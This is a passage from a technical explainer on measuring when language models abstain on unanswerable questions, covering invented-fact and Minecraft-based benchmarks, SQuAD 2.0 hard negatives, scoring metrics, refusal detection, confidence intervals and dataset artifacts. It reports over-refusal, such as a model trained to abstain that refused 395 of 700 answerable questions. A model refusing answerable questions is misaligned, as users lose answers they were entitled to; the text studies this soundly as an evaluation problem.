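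The result also depends on how the tester recognises a correct answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses matched only 8.2% of the TriviaQA answers exactly, but they contained on average 82.9% of the words in the accepted answers. Many responses evidently gave the right answer inside a longer sentence, and an exact-match filter would have kept most of those questions as "unknown". Searching the whole response for the answer is safer, although this can also mark a response correct when it mentions the answer but rejects it.

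Reporting known and unknown questions separately, as Shaier and colleagues did, avoids discarding data. The unknown group shows how often the model makes up an answer, and the known group shows how often it answers from memory when the text doesn't help.

### Inventing the facts

If the facts are invented, no model can have learned them in training. Monteiro and colleagues hired a company whose writers produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, on imaginary people, places and events. The documents look like ordinary news stories, company policies or local guides. One reports a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University.

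Other workers wrote five questions for each document, 89,770 in total. They saw only an automatic summary, so some questions have no answer in the full text. A third group read the document and either answered each question or marked it as unanswerable, for the same pay. About 20% of the questions were unanswerable. Writing and checking the questions cost 620 Indian rupees per document, or 124 per question.

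Inventing the facts mostly prevented models from answering from memory. Without the documents, GPT-4o's responses contained 8.6% of the words in the accepted answers, compared with 93.0% on TriviaQA. None of the six models tested this way matched more than 0.7% of the answers exactly. However, a model can guess some invented facts from general knowledge. When asked what a fictitious Dr. Moreno noted about lack of sleep and mental health, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly named a higher risk of depression and anxiety.

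Monteiro and colleagues also gave models the unanswerable questions with and without the document. The models replied "unanswerable" more often with the document, although it did not contain the answer.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behaviour on non-existent concepts was a reliable proxy for their behaviour on rare real ones. This is some evidence that invented material, despite being artificial, can show how a model behaves with real gaps in its knowledge.

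A more serious problem is that the wording of the questions reveals which ones are unanswerable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions alone in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, it ranked them correctly 98.2% of the time. Another classifier, using only the number of words in the question and the passage, reached an average accuracy of 95.3% across the two classes. On SQuAD 2.0, similar classifiers scored 50.6–54.3%, close to guessing.

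This construction artifact matters most for models trained on the dataset, because a model that has never seen the labels cannot have learned the pattern. A tester can avoid the artifact by using only the answerable questions and swapping their documents, but the test still requires that the model not know the answers from training.

Invented facts stay unknown only until a model trains on them. Monteiro and colleagues therefore scheduled their dataset for release in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025, and recommended testing on the latest. They also proposed comparing a model's scores on the first and latest parts, since a higher score on the first would suggest that the model had seen it before. All five parts are now public, so these precautions no longer work for models trained since the last release.

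### Using facts newer than the model

Real facts can serve the same purpose if they are newer than both the model's training data and the searchable collection. *DeclineCraft* does this with Minecraft, which regularly gains new items and creatures. Its searchable collection has 2,642 pages from the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. The facts for the unanswerable questions come from 170 pages created after that date.

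A language model first makes up a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, from three random older passages. It then adds a question about a fact from a related newer page. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the collection covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

A second language model checked that the older pages don't contain the answer. The researchers also reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 malformed ones. The final set has 300 unanswerable questions and 700 answerable ones.

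The scenario makes the test harder because it leads the search towards familiar pages. When the researchers removed the scenario for ten models, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

Some models have no published training cut-off, so the researchers checked for leaks by asking the unanswerable questions without any retrieved passages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. Its correct answers must have been guesses based on how older items work. No model without a published cut-off did better, so the researchers found no sign of leaks. However, a model can often guess a new fact correctly, and the benchmark still counts this as a failure to abstain.

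The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering), for 40 configurations in total. Most were open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The rest included smaller commercial models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but not the strongest models of 2026. The researchers prompted the models to decline if neither the passages nor their own knowledge contained the answer.

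Each configuration ran in three settings: without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two more rounds of searching if the model judged its passages insufficient. The table shows the averages.

| | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: model abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: model denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
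| Unanswerable: model answered | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: model attempted an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The denials are a separate category because an item missing from a model's sources may still exist. Qwen3 32B, for example, replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. The researchers count this as a failure, which is strict because the prompt did not mention that the game might have newer items. Counting denials as abstentions would raise the average with one search from 56.4% to 70.2%.

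Models correctly abstained more often after one search, but further searches reversed some of this gain and barely improved accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature, after one search. After more searches, it found a page about the older Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. Extra text alone may cause such mistakes, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention on average.

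Abstention rates varied widely between models. With one search and no thinking, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often (87.7%) but attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Qwen3-Next abstained on 13.0%. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention.

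Training a model to follow the text-only view, abstaining whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer, did not solve the problem. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from, but it also refused 395 of the 700 answerable ones. The search had missed the source passage for only about 63 of the 700, so most of these refusals came when the retrieved documents included that passage.

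## How is abstention scored, and what can a single score hide?

Trust-Align 3B did well on unanswerable questions and badly on answerable ones, so its performance needs a separate score for each. SQuAD 2.0 averages results on both kinds of question into one score, which depends on how many of each kind the test contains.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD's scoring program ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles such as "the". Exact match gives 1 point if the model's answer is identical to an accepted answer, and 0 if not. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the accepted answer, recall is the share of the accepted answer's words that the model gave, and

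F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the accepted answer is "gravity" and the model answers "the force of gravity". Scoring ignores the article "the", and one of the three remaining words is correct, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1, F1 is 0.5 and exact match is 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the program uses the one that gives the highest score. The score for the whole test is the average over all questions, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

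A negative has no accepted answer to compare with the model's response, so Rajpurkar and colleagues give 1 point for abstaining and 0 for any other response, under both measures. Abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing on those questions.

### A program that always abstains

A program that abstains on every question gets 1 point for each negative and 0 for the rest, so it scores 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. The best model that Rajpurkar's team tested scored 66.3, which is closer to this baseline than to human performance.

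A program that reads perfectly but never abstains would get all 4,530 answerable questions right and all the negatives wrong, for a score of 51.1. That is only 2.2 points higher than the score of a program that abstains on every question without reading anything.

The baseline accuracy from always abstaining depends on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on 1,280 RepLiQA questions, 260 of them unanswerable, so always abstaining would be right only 20.3% of the time.

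### How the share of negatives changes the ranking

Suppose a test has N questions and a share p of them are negatives. The model averages A on the answerable questions and abstains on R percent of the negatives. The answerable questions contribute (1 − p)N × A to the total and the negatives contribute pN × R. Dividing by N gives the test score:

S = (1 − p)A + pR

Model X is good at reading comprehension but seldom abstains (A = 90, R = 30). Model Y is worse at comprehension but good at abstaining (A = 80, R = 95).

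| Share of negatives (p) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 | 81.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 87.5 |

X wins the first test and Y wins the second by a wide margin, although neither model has changed. They tie when X's lead on the answerable questions equals Y's lead on the negatives:

10(1 − p) = 65p, so p = 10/75 ≈ 0.13

If a tester publishes A and R separately, readers can work out S for whatever share of unanswerable questions they expect in practice.

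Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used RepLiQA to compare classifiers that estimate the probability that a passage answers a question. They measured Brier loss, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for answerable, 0 for unanswerable), so lower is better. A classifier that used the internal state of the language model Qwen2.5-7B had a loss of 0.028, against 0.041 for the word-counting classifier described earlier. On the unanswerable questions alone, the word counter did better, with a loss of 0.050 against 0.098. This difference had little effect on the overall loss because there were about four answerable questions for each unanswerable one. When the two kinds were weighted equally, the word counter had the lower loss.

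### Two kinds of error

A model can fail by answering a negative, which the false answer rate counts, or by abstaining on an answerable question, which has a rate of its own:

false abstention rate = answerable questions abstained on / all answerable questions

The false answer rate is simply 100% minus R. The false abstention rate is harder to recover from the test score, because A mixes abstentions with wrong answers. If a model has a false abstention rate of b, and it is right on a share Q of the answerable questions that it does answer, then under exact match

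A = (1 − b) × Q

A model can score an A of 80% by answering every question and getting a fifth of them wrong, or by abstaining on a fifth and getting the rest right. People who rely on the answers would probably prefer the model that abstains.

Some abstentions on answerable questions are sensible, because the model would have answered wrongly. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* therefore counts false abstentions only on questions the model answered correctly when given the full evidence.

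Other benchmarks report the precision and recall of abstention. Recall is the same as R. Precision is the share of abstentions that fall on negatives, and it depends on p. Suppose a model abstains on 90% of negatives and 10% of answerable questions. In a test with 500 of each, 450 of its 500 abstentions are right, a precision of 90%. With 100 negatives and 900 answerable questions, only 90 of its 180 abstentions are right, a precision of 50%. Papers also combine precision and recall into an "F1", which is different from the F1 that measures shared words. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was generally high for the models they tested, but recall alone doesn't show whether a model abstains too often, since a program that always abstains has perfect recall.

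### Choosing a threshold

Many fine-tuned readers estimate the probability that a question has no answer, and abstain when that probability exceeds a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model the best F1 on the development set, then used it on the test set. This worked slightly better than always taking the model's most probable response. They suggest this may be because the training set has a smaller share of negatives than the test set.

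A language model that writes its replies has no such threshold built in, but a tester can construct one. Zhang and colleagues added up the log probabilities the model gave each token of the required abstention response. The tester can also prompt the model to state its confidence.

A threshold that suits one kind of negative may not suit another. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of "no answer" to four items of each kind:

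| Items | Probability of "no answer" |
|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 |
| Random negatives | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Hard negatives | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 |

Any threshold between 0.45 and 0.85 separates the answerable items from the random negatives perfectly, so a tester might pick the midpoint, 0.65. At that threshold the model answers three of the four hard negatives, a false answer rate of 75%. Most of these errors come from the choice of threshold, since a threshold of 0.47 would cut the rate to 25% without causing any false abstentions.

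Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in an early experiment, where they trained classifiers on negatives with empty contexts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions, was 1.000 when the test negatives also had empty contexts. It fell to 0.500 when the test negatives were SQuAD's own unanswerable passages, which is what a program gets by giving every item the same label. The researchers later got much stronger classifiers by reading from a better layer of the model, so the threshold was not the only problem.

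The result also depends on what the tester wants the threshold to achieve. In another experiment, Zhang's team used a classifier to veto answers from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Without the veto, the model scored 70.65 on SQuAD 2.0's development set. When the team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a small calibration set, the score rose to 79.69. When they instead chose a threshold that let through at most 5% of the model's answers to the unanswerable calibration questions, the same classifier vetoed 3,078 exactly correct answers and the score fell to 60.19.

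### Measures that need no threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a model ranks the items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen negative gets a higher probability of "no answer" than a randomly chosen answerable question, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

In the example above, every random negative outranks every answerable item, so all 16 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 1. With the hard negatives, the one at 0.30 ranks below the answerable item at 0.45, but the other 15 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Recalibrating the probabilities cannot fix the misordered pair, because any adjustment that keeps higher scores higher leaves the order unchanged.

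AUROC depends on which negatives the test set includes, but not on their share of it. It doesn't measure whether the threshold in use is a good one.

A risk–coverage curve shows how much accuracy a user gains when a model answers only the questions it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Any answer to a negative is wrong, so adding negatives to a test usually raises the curve.

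Suppose a model answers four questions, from most to least confident, and gets three right. If it is least confident about its wrong answer, the risk stays at zero until the fourth question, then rises to 25%. If it is most confident about the wrong answer, the risk starts at 100% and falls to 50%, 33% and 25%. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but in the second case the model's confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain.

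The area under the curve sums this up as the average risk. With the questions in order of confidence, and y equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one:

area = (1/n) × Σₖ [1 − (y₁ + … + yₖ)/k], for k from 1 to n

This gives 0.06 for the first model and 0.52 for the second. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* uses the same formula but also counts a correct abstention as a correct response, so its areas cannot be compared with those from the usual version.

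### Recognising a refusal

All these measures depend on the scoring program correctly distinguishing abstentions from answers. This is easy with a fine-tuned reader, which returns an empty answer when it abstains, but a language model might write "The passage doesn't mention this" or make the same point in the middle of a long paragraph.

One way to score abstention is to require a fixed string. Zhang and colleagues told models to reply with exactly "UNANSWERABLE" and counted nothing else as an abstention. This method is easy to reproduce, but it counts a refusal worded differently as a false answer. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's rejection rate in English was 24.67% by fixed string and 45.00% when a language model judged the same replies.

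A list of phrases catches more refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) gives "I cannot" and "I am sorry" as examples, and mentions classifiers trained to detect refusals as another option. Longer lists also produce false matches. For example, a search for "unknown" would count "the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier" as an abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reduces such mistakes by searching only the final answer, which the model must put in a box, not the reasoning before it.

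Another approach is to force the output into a fixed format. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, the software restricts the model's output to a form with four fields, the first of which must be "answer" or "abstain". The first field therefore always records a decision, although a model could still choose "answer" and write "not stated" in the next field. The model can also see from the form that abstaining is allowed. Even the prompt meant to contain no cue to abstain ends with instructions that list "abstain" as an option, so the experiment cannot measure how often the models would abstain unprompted.

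A language model acting as judge can recognise refusals in any wording, but it also makes mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. Their prompt also includes the label for whether the tested model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. When the label calls for abstention, the judge may be more likely to count a vague reply as one, which would inflate the tested model's score.

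An evaluation can also combine a phrase list with a judge. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* first searches the boxed answer for listed phrases, then passes only the replies without a match to a judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge can catch refusals that the list misses, but it can't correct the list's false matches, because it doesn't receive those replies.

Such errors can also shrink the differences between models. If a judge misses a share m of the abstentions and wrongly flags a share f of the answers, then

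measured rate = R(1 − m) + (1 − R)f

Suppose m and f are both 12%. A model that abstains on 95% of negatives will appear to abstain on 84%, and one that abstains on 5% will appear to abstain on 16%. The tester can estimate m and f by labelling a sample of replies by hand, preferably from every model in the comparison, since some models hedge more than others.

Blank and unfinished replies need a scoring rule too. SQuAD's scoring program counts a blank reply as an abstention, but *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* does not in its test with conflicting sources. Zhang and colleagues limited replies to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave no points for the few that ran over, whatever the question. This lowered scores by at most 0.19 points.

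### How certain is the rate?

If a model answers a share r of n independent negatives, the standard error of that rate is

SE = √(r(1 − r)/n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × SE, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. For a false answer rate of 10% on 400 negatives, the standard error is 1.5 points and the margin is about 3.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The interval also fails when a model makes no errors, because r = 0 gives a margin of zero. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws items from the results, has the same flaw because no redraw can contain an error that never occurred, so *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports intervals from 0.0 to 0.0 for models that answered none of 202 negatives. The rule of three, used earlier for mislabelled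 pairs, gives a more realistic upper bound of 3/202, or 1.5%.

The formula also assumes independent items, and five random contexts for one question are not independent, since a model may answer all five from memory. The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey sampling, measures how much precision this costs:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of contexts per question and ρ is the correlation between results for the same question. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items.

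Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with five contexts each, giving 5,000 negatives. If the results for a question always agree, ρ is 1, the design effect is 5 and the negatives give only as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. If the chance of success instead varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, as in an example of Miller's, ρ is one third, the design effect is 2.33 and the negatives are equivalent to about 2,140 independent ones. At a false answer rate of 50%, the margin of error is then 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 if all the negatives are treated as independent and 3.1 with one context per question.

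To get the correct margin of error without estimating ρ, the tester can average the five results for each question and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. The tester can also bootstrap whole questions, keeping each question's contexts together, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with any group of related items.

Miller found that such corrections can be large. On MGSM, a mathematics test with each question in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the uncorrected one. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05. SQuAD's questions also share paragraphs and articles. Its 2.0 development set has only 35 articles, and according to *GYROval*, these corrections tend to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

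Comparing two models on the same negatives gives a more precise result because both tend to find the same questions hard. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question, then averaging. Suppose two false answer rates differ by 5 points, each with a standard error of 2 points, and the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. If the results are treated as separate tests, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 5.5 points, so the gap could be chance. Using the per-question differences reduces the margin to 3.9 points, which makes the gap statistically significant.

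## Are randomly drawn negatives too easy?

A low false answer rate means little if a model can identify the negatives without reading closely. Rajpurkar and colleagues made this objection to the automatic methods available in 2018 and built SQuAD 2.0 to address it. They wanted each question to seem relevant to its passage, because otherwise a program could identify the negatives by counting shared words. They also wanted the passage to contain a plausible answer. If the question is which company was founded in 1992 and the passage mentions no company, a program can abstain without checking any facts.

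A random passage nearly always fails the relevance requirement, as the oxygen paragraph does for the question about precipitation. It may still contain a plausible answer by chance, as when a "when" question is paired with a passage full of dates.

### Do plausible answers matter?

Rajpurkar and colleagues argued that Levy's negatives were easy to identify because 65% of them had no plausible answer. That figure comes from a sample of 40 negatives that Levy and colleagues read, so the true share could be between about 50% and 78%.

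Levy's team also found that, on the same 40 negatives, its model wrongly answered 2 of the 14 that had a plausible answer and 1 of the 26 that did not. The difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence, because if three errors fell on the 40 negatives at random, at least two would be among those 14 about 28% of the time.

SQuAD 2.0 provides better evidence, because its question writers highlighted a plausible answer for every negative. When the three models Rajpurkar's team tested answered a negative, 49–55% of their answers exactly matched the highlighted words, as did 46% of the answers from people who made the same mistake. A paragraph contains thousands of possible spans, so the plausible answers clearly attracted both models and people.

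### How people wrote the hard negatives

The crowdworkers saw a paragraph and, as examples, its existing answerable questions. They wrote new questions that mentioned things in the paragraph but had no answer there. In an example from the instructions, the paragraph quotes the United Nations Development Programme's definition of decentralization, and the existing question asks what decentralization is according to that programme. Changing "the United Nations Development Programme" to "the local government" makes the question unanswerable, and the quoted definition becomes the plausible answer.

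This produced 53,775 negatives. To reduce noise, the researchers threw out the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, since people who misunderstood the task tended to give up early. They then read 100 negatives from the development set and sorted them by what made them unanswerable:

| What the writer did | Share |
|---|---|
| Asked for something else that the paragraph does not state | 24% |
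| Swapped a name, number or date | 21% |
| Used an antonym | 20% |
| Used a phrase incompatible with what the paragraph describes | 15% |
| Added or removed a negation | 9% |
| Set a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets | 4% |
| Wrote a question that the paragraph does answer | 7% |

The last row is label noise. A perfect reader would answer those questions and be marked wrong. If the 7% rate holds for the whole set, that reader would lose about 3.5 points on a test with equal numbers of negatives and answerable questions.

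### The 2018 comparison

To find out whether the extra work was worthwhile, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same three models on three kinds of negative. The first kind paired questions with other paragraphs of the same article, chosen by TF-IDF. The second came from a program that edited answerable questions, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. The third was the crowdworkers' questions.

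The simplest of the models, BiDAF-No-Answer, came from Levy's team. The original BiDAF gives every word in the passage a score as the possible start of the answer and another as its possible end. Levy's team added an imaginary extra word whose score the model learns in training. After the model converts the scores into probabilities,

P(no answer) = P(answer starts at the extra word) × P(answer ends at the extra word)

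The learned score is a threshold that a real span has to exceed. The other two models were versions of Clark and Gardner's DocQA, one with ELMo and one without. ELMo is a set of word representations taken from a language model.

The researchers kept everything else as similar as they could. They made automatic training negatives only for the 285 articles where SQuAD 2.0 has human-written ones. They tested on the same development articles and answerable questions, with roughly one negative per answerable question. The table shows F1.

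| Model | Same-article paragraphs | Rule-edited questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best model scored 15.4 points lower with human-written negatives than with same-article paragraphs, and 22 points lower than with rule-edited questions.

These scores average the answerable questions and the negatives, so they understate the difference between types of negatives. DocQA + ELMo scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. If it did equally well on the answerable questions here, and those were half of the total, its abstention rate on the negatives would be 2 × F1 − 85.8. That is about 93% for rule-edited questions, 80% for same-article paragraphs and 49% for human-written questions. The real rates were probably somewhat higher, because a model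 that can abstain loses some points on answerable questions.

The experiment did not include random negatives. Paragraphs from the same article share a subject with the question, so passages from unrelated articles would presumably have been easier to reject.

The results for rule-edited questions are harder to reconcile with the two requirements. These questions stay on topic, and the passage usually still contains the original answer, which remains plausible, yet all three models scored highest on them. One likely reason is that the models trained on questions edited by the same rules and learned to recognise the edits. Rajpurkar and colleagues complain that the rules produce little variety. Some same-article paragraphs may also have contained the answer, which would have lowered the same-article scores.

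### SQuAD 2.0 scores since then

Models caught up with people on SQuAD 2.0 within a year. The best F1 on Stanford's leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set, was 66.3 in May 2018. Google's BERT reached 83.1 that November, and in March 2019 a combination of several BERT-based models passed the human scores of 89.5 F1 and 86.8 exact match. The top entry, IE-Net from June 2021, has an F1 of 93.2 and an exact match of 90.9.

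Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) report the most recent figures for language models in *SAGE-QA*. They used 10,000 questions from the public development set, 5,010 of them negatives, and told each model to return an empty list if the passage had no answer. They also fine-tuned three open-weight models on 87,000 examples from the SQuAD 2.0 training set.

| Model | Exact match, prompted | False answer rate, prompted | Exact match, fine-tuned | False answer rate, fine-tuned |
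|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 51.1% | 90.9 | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3 | 39.8% | 87.5 | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 28.9% | 94.2 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 8.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 11.3% | – | – |

The score of 94.2 is the highest here, but it isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard scores because the questions are different. Claude and Gemini, which both now have successors, abstained on only about 3% of the answerable questions, so frequent refusals don't explain their low false answer rates.

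It is doubtful that most of those few false answers were mistakes. Sekharan and colleagues gave them to another language model, gpt-6-luna, along with the passage and question but without the label, and asked whether the passage supported the answer. The judge accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers to negatives and 517 of Gemini's 564. The researchers do not call these label errors, because a single judge may accept too many answers. But Claude's 385 accepted answers are 7.7% of the negatives, close to the 7% that Rajpurkar's team found answerable eight years earlier. If the judge was right every time, Claude's real false answer rate was 41 out of 4,625, or 0.9%.

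The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B answered 5.4% of the negatives. If about 7% really are answerable, it must have abstained on some questions that the passage does answer, perhaps because it had learned to recognise when a writer was trying to make a question unanswerable. This is a guess, since the 7% comes from only 100 questions. Either way, the differences among the best models are now about as large as the noise in the labels, so SQuAD 2.0 is no longer much use for comparing how carefully they read.

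### Testing for construction artifacts

Testers usually look for construction artifacts by hiding part of each item and training a simple classifier to predict which items are negatives from the question alone, the number of words alone, or the number of words that the question and passage share. The classifier should be tested on documents it did not train on, so that it cannot rely on memorised topics. None of these inputs determines whether the passage answers the question, so if the classifier scores higher than always choosing the more common label would, the labels can be partly predicted without reading the passage for an answer.

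Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, ran the question-only test with BERT on three datasets and compared the results with those of full question-answering models, which were also given the text. One of the datasets, TyDi QA, pairs questions written by native speakers of 11 languages with Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a question was answerable.

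| Dataset | Always the commoner label | Question only | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |

On SQuAD 2.0, the question alone accounts for 13 of the 44 points that the full model gains over the baseline. On Natural Questions it accounts for 14 of 24, even though the negatives there weren't constructed but are real searches for which annotators found no answer on the page. Asai and Choi looked at 50 Natural Questions items that both models had labelled correctly. About a third were too vague or weren't really questions. Another 14% needed complex reasoning, often to compile a list or find the best of something, as in "top 10 air defense systems in the world". A single paragraph seldom does either. A model that picks up on such clues has learned which kinds of searches tend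 to go unanswered, even if it hasn't read the page.

The clues in SQuAD 2.0 come from the question writers' habits. Sen and Saffari (2020) report in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* that 85% of the dataset's questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. They also negated questions and counted how often models still gave the original answer. Models trained on other datasets did so 48–94% of the time, while the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so less than 3% of the time. Sen and Saffari attribute this to the model having learned that negated questions usually have no answer, not to it understanding negation.

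If a weak baseline fails, that is poor evidence that a dataset is free of clues, because the baseline may be unable to use them. Zhang and colleagues trained question-only classifiers on SQuAD 2.0, and the simpler ones did little better than guessing, while BERT got 63%.

### Which tests do random negatives pass?

Random negatives do well on most of these tests. When each question appears once with its own passage and once with a swapped one, a classifier that sees only the question scores exactly 50%. If each passage also appears once with its own question and once with a swapped one, a classifier that sees only the passage or its length scores exactly 50% too.

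Randomly drawn negatives fail on word overlap, and matching it would require giving up random selection. Low overlap also differs from clues like "never", which help only a model that has seen the dataset's labels. A passage that shares no important words with a question is unlikely to answer it, so any model with a rough sense of topic can reject most random negatives, whatever it trained on.

Hard negatives rule out this shortcut but can teach models another. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) suspected that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 find the sentence most similar to the question and decide from that sentence alone whether to abstain. To test this, they left the answer in the passage and added a sentence that repeats most of the question with "not" in front of an adjective. For example, one question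 asks what choice is typically left independent when keeping a discussion abstract. The answer is "encoding", and they added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent".

This sentence doesn't change the answer, but F1 on the answerable questions fell from 84.8 to 24.2 for BERT, from 78.1 to 21.0 for RoBERTa and from 87.3 to 28.6 for SpanBERT. On 38–45% of the questions, the models switched from answering correctly to abstaining. That fits the researchers' explanation, although such clumsy sentences might confuse a model for other reasons.

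Training on hard negatives had some benefit. In another experiment, Tran and colleagues added misleading sentences like those of Jia and Liang and did not let the models abstain. RoBERTa lost 16.4 points after training on SQuAD 2.0 and 21.0 after training on SQuAD 1.1. Training on the negatives had made it better at distinguishing the right answer from the misleading one, but when it could abstain, it often did so instead of giving the right answer.

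### ChainCheck: edited passages leave traces

In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for artifacts in negatives made for questions that need two or more passages. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director, and a second gives the director's birthplace. A tester can make a negative by removing both passages and leaving only unrelated ones, by removing just one, or by changing the director's name in the second passage so that it describes somebody else.

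The researchers made all three kinds from MuSiQue, a dataset of such questions, and trained a classifier on surface features: word overlap with the question, length and near-duplicate text. They measured its AUROC by comparing each complete set of passages only with the negative made from it.

| How the negative was made | AUC of the surface classifier |
|---|---|
| All supporting passages removed | 0.959 |
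| One supporting passage removed | 0.922 |
| A name substituted in one passage | 0.568 |

By this measure, substitution nearly solves the problem. A random passage is more like the first row because it contains nothing relevant to the question.

But the surface classifier could not detect that someone had edited the text. Han and colleagues built 2,214 similar pairs from HotpotQA and used Llama 3.1 8B to score how probable the wording of each passage was, one passage at a time, ignoring the question's chain of evidence. This scorer reached an AUC of 0.997. A different person's name in the middle of an otherwise coherent biography is improbable text, and a language model can detect that without seeing the question. The eleven systems meant to judge the evidence scored between 0.732 and 0.998, but since wording alone is enough for a near-perfect score on these pairs, such a score does not show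 that a system follows the evidence. The figures of 0.568 and 0.997 come from different datasets and detectors, and Han and colleagues describe the HotpotQA analysis as exploratory, so the gap between them is not a precise measurement.

Han and colleagues added a control to separate the two abilities. They changed the name in both passages, which edits the text but keeps the chain intact, because the film's new director is also the person in the biography. An ideal system would have no preference between this version and the original, and would prefer it to the broken one.

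One of their systems was a small classifier trained on the internal state of Qwen3.8-27B. On a slightly larger set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, it preferred the original to the broken version 99.5% of the time. It also preferred the original to the intact but edited version 93% of the time, so it was mostly reacting to the edits. Gemma 4 31B, which had no training on the task, scored lower on the ordinary test of original against broken, at 86%. But it showed little preference between the two intact versions (55%), and it preferred the intact edited version to the broken one 82% of the time, against 69% for the classifier. The ordinary test therefore ranked the classifier above Gemma, even though Gemma was better at telling intact evidence from broken evidence when both versions had been edited.

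Part of that contrast arises because the control has two edited passages and the broken version has only one. When the researchers edited two passages in both versions, the classifier chose the intact version about 91% of the time and Gemma about 94%. This suggests the classifier could follow the link, but its ordinary score also reflected a strong bias against edited text.

Another experiment used every edited passage equally often in intact and broken sets, so that rating passages one at a time could not help. All eleven systems still preferred the intact set in 81–98% of comparisons. A program that only checked whether a name in one passage matched the title of the other scored 100%. Each control removed one shortcut, but reasoning was still not the simplest explanation for the scores. Han and colleagues advise anyone who builds a benchmark by editing text to include edited items whose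 answer is intact, so that users can see how much of a score comes from noticing the edits.

### The case for random negatives

Random negatives avoid this problem because nobody edits them. Each passage is ordinary text that answers some other question, so a scorer can't identify it by odd wording.

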